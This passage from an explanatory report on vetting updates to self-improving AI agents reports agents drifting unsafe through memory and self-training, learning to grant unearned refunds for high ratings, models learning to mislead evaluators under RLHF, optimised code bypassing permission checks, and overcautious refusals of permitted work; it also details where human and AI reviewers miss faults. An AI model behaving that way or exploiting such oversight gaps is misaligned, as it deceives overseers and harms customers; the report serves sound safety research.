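These approval rules work much less well when conditions change. In another simulation, the candidates were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them at those times, and average sensitivity fell to 0.687, below the 0.712 the program would have achieved with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error guarantee holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the automatic rule to handle updates in between. An airline would also have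 to give its original agent the current refund rules before each comparison, or it would fail cases merely because its instructions were out of date.

### Side effects of narrow repairs

Engineers naturally test a repair on the fault it was meant to fix, but its worst effects may be elsewhere. Betley and others reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. A loop that trains on the code users keep could pick up insecure examples by accident, because some of that code has unnoticed security flaws.

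That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that ordinary repairs have this effect. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, note that the insecure examples were curated, whereas a real series of repairs would mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Gong and colleagues add that such experiments do not by themselves establish drift across updates. Finding out how much the effect matters in practice would require a series of realistic repairs, with broad tests after each one.

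Shao and colleagues studied self-improving agents without giving them any deliberately bad examples. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's own improvement process leads to unintended harm, and they looked for it in weights, memory, tools and *workflow* (the order in which an agent's components do their work).

The tests of weight updates included models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents programming tasks and then learns by solving them. These models became less safe on every benchmark, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run, measured every ten steps. A separate agent that had taught itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

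Memory had a larger effect in one experiment. A programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an openly available model, spent three rounds on software repair tasks and summarised the strategies that had worked, with no change to its weights. Before the repair tasks, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. When it could read its summaries, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

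Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a reviewer who expected a slow decline would have had no warning. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the collapse precisely, but the logs make this cause plausible.

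In a larger test with 40 hand-written cases, the agents' memories contained past conversations in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Across the seven models, an average of 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the memory was empty. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the agents, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the problem would occur in real use.

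Nobody approved these memories one by one, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a human reviewer might have missed the bad ones. The agents in the study collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites and doing household chores, and then received harmful requests. Compliance with those requests rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the increases are small, but 21 increases out of 21 are hard to attribute to chance.

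To test whether the longer prompt was responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 51 percent of the harmful browser requests when it had notes collected during use, but with 38 percent when it had the extra instructions, close to its original 37 percent. The researchers read the conversations that had turned unsafe and found that most of the notes responsible described how to carry out a task and gave the agent no reason to stop. A reviewer who read any one of these notes would have had no reason to reject it. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agent less safe.

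*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often after researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory, and that agents with a more realistic memory system remained vulnerable. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent's notes spread when it stores whatever earned good feedback and later retrieves it for tasks that look similar.

Several remedies helped, but none fully restored safety. When Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, also below its starting level. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made agents refuse harmless requests as well.

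The airline can at least test the whole agent, with all its accumulated notes, on behaviour unrelated to the latest repair. Testing each new note on its own would miss the combined effect that Zhao and colleagues observed. Testing the whole agent still covers only the side effects that somebody thought of. The cause of a side effect may also be difficult to find later, because a bad habit can move from one part of the system to another. Gong and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. If engineers then train a model on the agent's work, deleting the skill will not remove the habit from the model's weights.

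The tool experiments show a different side effect, which is that a tool written for one task can be dangerous in another. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. Across 25 pairs of tasks that carried this risk, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, but others had been sound and became dangerous only because of how the agent later used them.

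### Approvals that no longer hold

An update can also become unsafe even if nobody changes it or the way the agent uses it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must check for permission before every protected action. The paper assigns a cost of 12 units to a full check and 1 unit to reading the version number of the user's access token. To reduce costs, a language model edits the agent's code so that it stores the result of the first check and repeats the check only when the version number changes. The new program passes every test and has a lower cost.

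Then the service introduces delegated permission, so that one user's access can depend on another's. If the other user loses access, the first user should lose it too, but the version number on the first user's token stays the same, so the optimised program continues to act without permission. The original program, which Zhang and colleagues call the *founder*, remains correct because it runs a full check every time.

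The researchers tested this with three language models as editors, across 72 separate edit histories. After four rounds of fully tested optimisation, they introduced either delegated permission or a similar hidden dependency. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, while every original program remained correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

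Ordinary editing quickly repaired the unsafe programs once the new tests were available. Getting the repaired versions into service was harder. Many self-improving systems keep an archive of past programs and choose among them by score, and those scores may date from before the change.

Zhang and colleagues examined this in 48 histories, using the archive and selection code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, another evolutionary programming system. They introduced the new dependency after the eighth edit. With the old scores still in place, the system selected an unsafe program at the hundredth edit in 22 of the 48 histories, even though each of those 22 archives contained a correct one. In one history, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new tests. The system kept choosing it even though correct programs from the ninth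 and thirteenth edits were available.

The researchers then recalculated every stored score at the twentieth edit and let the search continue to the sixtieth. They compared the results with those of an equally long search that kept the old scores. In the table, "fully correct" means a program took no unauthorised action and completed all permitted work.

| Result at the 60th edit, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
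|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not. One of the three programs that failed the independent tests stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all requests. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current. Refreshing scores cannot reveal such a fault if no test contains that sequence of events.

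The choice of which program to recheck also matters. In the 72 histories, rechecking only the program that the editor would revise next did not change which program was in service, and 22 histories still ended with an unsafe one. Rechecking the program chosen for service reduced that number to zero on the original tests and two on the independent tests, but required 23 percent more test runs.

An operator should therefore record the rules and conditions under which it approved each version, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. This works only if somebody notices the change. In the experiment, the researchers supplied new tests along with the new dependency. But if an airline's payment provider changes the meaning of a status code without announcing it, the airline might learn about it only from a customer's complaint.

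### When every candidate fails

A current test can detect a failure without stopping it. Under what Zhang and colleagues call the *keep rule*, the system picks a program that passed after each round, which may be the incumbent. If no program passed, the incumbent stays in service even though it failed too.

The researchers isolated the effect of this rule by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs and asking for two repairs of each. Both repairs failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. The keep rule left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while a rule that restored the founder made all 14 safe. In a longer experiment with 198 histories, the selected program was unsafe on 346 occasions after full testing began, and each time it was exactly the code that had just failed. Qwen3 Coder's histories accounted for 345 of these, so capable editors may rarely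 get stuck for long, but an unsafe program can still do damage while they work on the repair.

A safer rule is *validated rollback*, which restores an earlier version that passes the current tests and pauses the system if there is none. Restoring the last version that passed the old tests is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 72 histories after the permission change, 20 of the restored programs were unsafe and 15 made other errors. In another experiment, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the founder. The editor needed one round to find a repair in 23 histories and two rounds in the remaining one. In that history, pausing prevented the unsafe round that the keep rule allowed.

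An operator must also decide which version the engineers or the editing model should work on. Three weaker editors each received failed programs from their own earlier runs, 42 in all. After six rounds of editing the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe. When the editors started from the founder, a version that had worked, only one program was still unsafe. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and the stronger models repaired nearly everything from either starting point. Letting an editor start from a version that worked is still an easy precaution.

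Optimisation still reduced costs with these safeguards in place. Across 288 matched histories, ordinary cost-cutting reduced service costs by 60.9 percent but left only 193 programs fully correct. With validated rollback, all 288 were correct and service costs fell by 43.5 percent, not counting the cost of the tests.

The results depend on favourable conditions, since the researchers built the tasks, supplied a correct founder and used tests they assumed to be right. They also tried a more natural setting, based on the simulated airline and shop, in which a customer withdraws consent and then moves on to other matters. After four unrelated exchanges, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 42 of 224 cases before any optimisation and in 40 of 224 after six rounds. The agents often failed to account for the withdrawn consent, but optimisation did not make this worse. Permission errors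 may therefore be more dangerous where a loop rewrites code to make fewer checks than where it edits an agent's notes.

A pause also disrupts service. The airline's customers could not cancel anything while the agent was offline, unless staff took over. Restoring an old version may break things that now depend on the new one, so validated rollback needs a fallback that people have kept working.

### A world that reacts to the update

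Some updates pass accurate, current tests and still make things worse because they change how people behave. Suppose the airline considers waiving its $50 change fee for any customer who mentions illness. It replays last month's conversations, in which 50 customers were ill. The airline values the goodwill of each at $80, so the new instruction appears to gain $4,000 in goodwill and lose $2,500 in fees, a net gain of $1,500. Once the instruction is live, word spreads and 400 customers a month mention illness, of whom only 50 are ill. The goodwill is still worth $4,000, but the airline now loses $20,000 in fees, a net loss of $16,000 a month.

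Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call the missing property *improvement fidelity*, which means that an improvement according to the verifier remains an improvement after deployment. Let $\pi_0$ be the incumbent's policy and $\pi_1$ the candidate's. The verifier's estimate of the improvement and the real improvement are

$$G_{\text{est}} = V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_0), \qquad G_{\text{real}} = R(\pi_1, W_1) - R(\pi_0, W_0),$$

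where $V$ is the verifier's score, $R$ is the real value of a policy in a given world, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the worlds that result from having the incumbent or the candidate in service. In the fee example, the estimated improvement is positive and the real one is negative. The replay went wrong because it tested the new policy on customers who were still reacting to the old one. A driving program has the same problem if its developers test a lane change against recorded traffic, since the recorded cars cannot brake or swerve in response.

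A verifier that is very accurate on average can still approve an update that makes the system worse. If its error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, its estimate of any improvement is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. A small average error gives no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues imagine a verifier that scores a long list of policies perfectly, except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. With 100 policies whose true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average error is only 0.0002. But if the improvement loop proposes a move from the better neighbour to the worse one, the verifier will recommend it every time. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate the verifier is on the updates that its own loop tends to propose.

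Wang and colleagues set up 90 decisions, all in simulation, using two simplified poker games and Melting Pot, a collection of environments where several agents interact. Each decision offered a set of candidate updates and the option of making no change. In 51 of the 90, none of the options that a lightweight verifier rated highest was among the best after deployment.

In a second set of trials with Leduc, one of the poker games, updates that looked like improvements were harmful much more often when opponents had more steps to adapt. With one step, 2.5 percent of these updates turned out to be harmful. With eight steps, 51.7 percent did, so a verifier that did not account for adaptation would have misjudged about half of them.

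The proposed remedy, PIVOT-KG, is designed for cases where a more realistic test exists but takes too many resources to run on every candidate. It runs the current version and a candidate from the same starting point with the same random events, so that chance affects both equally. It then uses the limited number of realistic tests where a result is most likely to change the final choice, which rules out testing candidates that are almost certainly bad.

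Wang and colleagues compared PIVOT-KG with choosing the candidates to test at random, and measured *regret*, the gap in real value between the chosen option and the best one. In Leduc poker, PIVOT-KG reduced average regret from 0.046 to 0.009. It made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and the Melting Pot result was too uncertain to show whether it helped. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four realistic tests, regret fell from 0.0435 to 0.0055, but two earlier driving experiments had been inconclusive at their main budgets. The method seems useful mainly when a realistic test is precise enough to separate the leading candidates.

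Most operators do not have a realistic simulation of how their customers will adapt. The nearest substitute is a live trial, but these usually start with a small share of traffic, which can hide how customers react. If only one customer in a hundred gets the generous agent, there may be too few waived fees for word to spread. The airline could instead switch one whole country to the new instruction, compare it with similar countries, and wait long enough for customers there to learn what the agent will accept. That would expose more people to a bad update and delay the full release of a good one. Customers who had learned to mention illness might also keep doing so after the airline restored the old instruction.

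## How much can human reviewers catch?

Human reviewers are verifiers, and like tests and AI judges, they approve some harmful updates and reject some good ones. They also have limited time, and for some kinds of update they can see very little of what they are approving.

Suppose 10 percent of the proposals that reach the airline's reviewer are harmful, and she misses 20 percent of those. Each proposal then has a 2 percent chance of being a harmful one that she approves. If $h$ is the share of harmful proposals and $m$ is her miss rate, the chance of at least one harmful approval among $n$ proposals is

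$$P = 1 - (1 - hm)^n.$$

For 100 proposals this is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. A loop that sends her forty proposals a week would reach that number in two and a half weeks.

Halving either $h$ or $m$ lowers the figure to 63 percent, so better proposals help as much as a better reviewer. In practice the two numbers are linked. Automatic tests remove the faults that are easiest to detect, so most of the harmful proposals that reach the reviewer have already passed those tests. She will probably miss a larger share of these than of harmful proposals in general.

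### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that missing one harmful proposal doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss the next, but real mistakes cluster. For example, four reviewers in five might recognise every harmful proposal this loop produces, while the fifth recognises none because all the faults concern fare rules he never learned. The average miss rate is still 20 percent. An airline that picks one of the five at random now has only a 20 percent chance of approving anything harmful in 100 proposals, but if it picks the wrong person, it will approve about ten harmful proposals.

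Correlation also limits how much a second reviewer helps. If both reviewers have a miss rate of $m$ and their misses have correlation $\varphi$, the chance that both miss the same harmful proposal is $m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that, on safety-related questions, the correlation was 0.41 between the errors of people and those of an AI model, and 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies. The table applies these values to the airline, which approves a proposal only if both reviewers accept it.

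| Second reviewer | Harmful proposals that get past both | Chance of at least one harmful approval in 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 87% |
| Errors unrelated to the first reviewer's | 4% | 33% |
| Correlation of 0.41 | 10.6% | 65% |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 13.6% | 75% |
| The same errors as the first reviewer | 20% | 87% |

The middle rows are only illustrative, because Shi and colleagues studied answers to questions, not missed faults in updates. But moderate correlation removes more than half of the protection the airline would expect from a second, independent reviewer.

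### What a reviewer can inspect

The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of update. A reviewer can read an edited instruction or a stored memory in full but has difficulty foreseeing its consequences, as with Anthropic's instruction about wordiness and the harmless-looking notes that Zhao and colleagues studied.

A trained reviewer can read the code for tools and skills, but the code may not show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper gives the example of a request to run a routine-looking setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a reviewer of a new cancellation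 tool would learn more from a list of the bookings it changed in a trial run than from the line of code that calls it.

For a weight change, the reviewer has to rely mainly on test results and sample conversations. Samples often miss rare faults. If retraining makes the agent wrongly waive a fee in one conversation in 500, a reviewer who reads 100 conversations has an 18 percent chance of seeing it. She would have to read about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance.

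A third option is *model diffing*, which compares the old and new models directly. Its appeal, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), is that ordinary tests require knowing what to look for, while a comparison can bring up changes that nobody anticipated. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes three methods that need no access to the training data:

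- Watch the Weights subtracts the old weights from the new ones, layer by layer, and finds the directions in which training changed the model's internal signals most.
- Another method gives both models the first few tokens of ordinary text, unrelated to the training, and averages the difference in their internal activity.
- Diff Mining looks only at output probabilities and ranks the tokens that the new model favours more often than the old one did.

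If a list headed by "waive" and "goodwill" appeared after a round of training meant to teach confirmation, the airline's reviewer would have good reason to investigate. She could not tell from the list when the agent waives fees or for whom.

Researchers have successfully used diffing to study the internal mechanisms behind emergent misalignment and "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave when they receive a hidden cue. In both cases they already knew there was something to find, and it is much less clear how often the methods would find an unknown fault. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that the field had no systematic comparison of these methods and no established criteria for judging them. In their own comparison, a language model that described behavioural differences in plain words did about as well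 as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits internal activity into patterns people can interpret.

A reviewer cannot get an error rate from the published scores. Researchers tested Watch the Weights on whether it flags individual inputs that set off a hidden behaviour. They tested the activity-averaging method on whether an AI agent could use it to describe what a model had been trained on, with another model grading the description. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* concludes that these scores cannot be compared. *Diff Mining* (2026) says that earlier methods either need too much computing power or struggle with complex training. Even a pattern that shows up clearly in the new model may predate the update, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this attribution problem as an open challenge.

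A round of Meituan's training combines a few hundred repairs of many kinds, so it resembles the complex case more than the narrow, planted changes in most of these tests. A reviewer can therefore use diffing to decide where to look, but finding no problems this way is weak grounds for approval.

### More proposals than people can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged into the company's software per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of pull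 requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

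Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not establish how many faults they missed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-authored change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The reversal rate is an especially weak measure of harmful updates, because developers have to notice the harm before they reverse the update.

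The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so it may be an extreme case. But reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Changes made with AI were less likely to get a human review than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. The drop for other changes suggests that the extra volume also means human-written code gets less scrutiny.

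*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that writing code with AI made review more burdensome because changes were larger, more numerous and poorly prepared. Developers linked this burden to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up.

### Automation bias

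Even with more time, reviewers would still miss some problems, because people tend to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. It can lead to an error of omission, as when the airline's reviewer ignores a bad conversation because the dashboard raised no alarm. It can also lead to an error of commission, as when she approves a proposal on the dashboard's recommendation, even though the trace in front of her contradicts it.

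Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in settings such as courts and welfare offices. He argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can do this effectively. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. London police judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often overrode risk scores, but typically in ways that made outcomes worse.

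Green's second criticism is that requiring a human check makes a flawed algorithm look safe for an organisation to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a frontline employee who had no say in the algorithm's design. Green does not want to remove people from these decisions, but he proposes that an agency first show evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence for public review before using the algorithm.

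An update reviewer has some advantages over a judge with a risk score, because she can rerun a conversation, ask for more tests and keep the current version in service while she waits. Green's pattern also has exceptions. He cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So his evidence does not prove that update review must fail. His demand for proof still seems right, because an airline that has never measured its reviewer's miss rate can only guess how much she protects it.

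A high approval rate cannot replace that measurement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. People who manually approve fewer actions can even supervise more closely. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often.

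### How often people miss faults in trials

Some recent experiments have measured how often reviewers miss defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

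Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks (61 percent). Where they rated their confidence on a task they had missed, 79 percent of the ratings were four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed the defect more often than beginners (57 percent versus 17 percent), though the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

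If the airline's reviewer had a miss rate of 61 percent, the chance of at least one harmful approval in 100 proposals would be 99.8 percent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a professional who knows the airline's rules, and the researchers deliberately chose defects that pass the checks. But operators need human reviewers precisely to catch harmful proposals that pass the checks.

Approving an agent's actions while it works appears to be similarly hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through about 40 percent of those seven, compared with about 46 percent for an automated model reviewer.

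A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, at about 60 percent. They mostly chose the rule "ask me" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but having fewer prompts did not improve people's decisions.

Reviewers and organisations may also fail to act on the faults they catch. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts flagged 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 percent where it was right. OpenAI similarly released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

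### Does training on approval make faults harder to spot?

These trials treat the miss rate as a property of the reviewer, but training a model could raise it by changing the output she reviews. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards a model for answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. In one task, the model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the light checks that human evaluators tended to run.

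Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the setting, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they judged correct rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18 points. The trained models had begun to cite selective or invented evidence and write programs that were less readable but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

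Later work has undermined these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

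The percentages from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how fast reviewers fall behind. Training the proposal-writing model on which proposals people approve is still a concern, because a persuasive summary of a bad update would get the same reward as a good update. An operator can avoid much of this problem by rewarding the model for how an update performs months later, or by not training it on approvals at all.

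### Ways to catch more

One remedy is to have reviewers focus on changes where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to detect. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring how thoroughly people review the rest. Restricting what an agent can access also leaves reviewers with far fewer decisions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut approval prompts by 84 percent. The same paper finds that screening requests by risk is the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product used it at the time.

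There is little evidence that people use the freed time well. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Given Yan's result, cutting prompts alone may achieve nothing.

Independent evidence looks more promising. Participants who missed silent defects readily recognised faulty code when they saw a check fail. A new test, written by someone who has not seen the proposal, can make a silent fault visible. The airline's reviewer could ask for both versions to be run on twenty conversations in which customers hesitate before cancelling, rather than rely on the proposal's own examples.

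AI can supply evidence without giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on 1,918 fact-checking examples. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest with evidence it had gathered. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent when people decided their share unassisted. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and forms of assistance that steered them towards an answer became harmful.

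An operator can also plant faults by mixing proposals it knows to be harmful into the reviewer's queue, counting how many she approves, and withdrawing them before release. This is the only remedy that measures the miss rate $m$ directly, but the estimate is rough. If she misses 10 of 50 planted faults, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. The chance of at least one harmful approval in 100 proposals would then be between 68 and 97 percent. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, or she will learn to tell them apart.

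Planting defects may also keep reviewers alert. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning wears off quickly, so planting defects only occasionally might do little. Participants also improved from 28 to 51 percent between the first and second rounds, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. Practice may explain part of that gain, and their confidence was about as high as before.

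### Help from an AI reviewer

AI systems are becoming good at finding bugs in code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects. AI reviewers then examined the changes that had introduced them. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. A model from five months earlier did so in 47.7 percent.

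Human reviewers caught some of these bugs before the change was merged, but others were found only afterwards. The best AI reviewer found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had missed before the merge. It did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require knowledge of distant parts of the program. Results on private company code were up to 25.5 percent lower. The test counts only known bugs found, so false alarms within an AI reviewer's five comments don't lower its score. Some AI reviewers were also misled by inaccurate descriptions of a change, which matters in a loop where the proposer writes the description.

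A good AI reviewer does not automatically make its human partner more accurate. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, and the AI was right 65.3 percent. Their errors only partly overlapped, so someone who always picked the right answer when the group and the AI disagreed would have reached 78 percent.

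The researchers then let people see the AI's suggestions. On questions that the AI answered wrongly, the groups' accuracy fell from about 36 percent to about 21 percent with either of two forms of help. On questions that it answered correctly, accuracy rose. Overall accuracy therefore changed by no more than two points, which hid the loss of the corrections that human reviewers are there to make. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with one form of help and 84.9 percent with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not establish cause. On average, even the best automatic method for choosing between the human and the AI answer did slightly worse than the better of the two sources alone.

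Experiments with code review suggest the same. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers who started from an AI-written review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. According to a summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), they focused on the places the AI had flagged, and they overlooked problems elsewhere. The AI reviewers of 2026 are much better, but people may also defer more to a better assistant.

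The evidence is mixed. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that when people checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded, those with AI assistance generally outperformed both unassisted people and the AI assistant alone. The difference may arise because checking a case file against a list of legal requirements gives people something definite to verify. If so, that favours giving update reviewers a checklist tied to evidence instead of a general recommendation.

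The most serious objection to AI assistance is that the assistant may make the same mistakes as the model proposing the change. If that model always treats "cancel it, I'm sure" as consent, it may write an instruction to do so, and a similar model may then approve the instruction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The problem could therefore grow just as people find faults harder to detect and defer more to AI.

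Using an assistant from another company may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which supports mixing suppliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both findings may hold because the papers covered different tasks, but an airline that uses AI to judge its updates should give more weight to the second.

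A human reviewer tends to share fewer errors with the AI model proposing a change than a second model would, but this advantage is lost if she reads an AI assistant's verdict before forming her own. It would be sensible for her to record a decision first and then see the assistant's objections, along with the traces or failing tests behind them. She could check this evidence herself, and a failing test is useful even if the model that wrote it shares some blind spots with the model that proposed the change.

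## Which updates need a person's approval?

Reviewers miss many harmful updates, and a loop can produce more proposals than they have time to read. An operator therefore has to decide which updates a person must approve and which can go live without one. Wang and Qi propose a rule for this. A change may go live unattended only if the operator has stored the version it replaces and has measured how reliable the verifier is. If either is missing, a person decides. In symbols, both of these must hold:

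$$g = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma \ge \sigma_{\min}.$$

The value of $g$ is 0 if the operator can undo the change by restoring a stored copy. It is 1 if no copy exists, so a person or system has to write the reversal from scratch and get it past the verifier. The verifier's strength is $\sigma$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest strength the operator will accept, given the harm a wrong approval would do.

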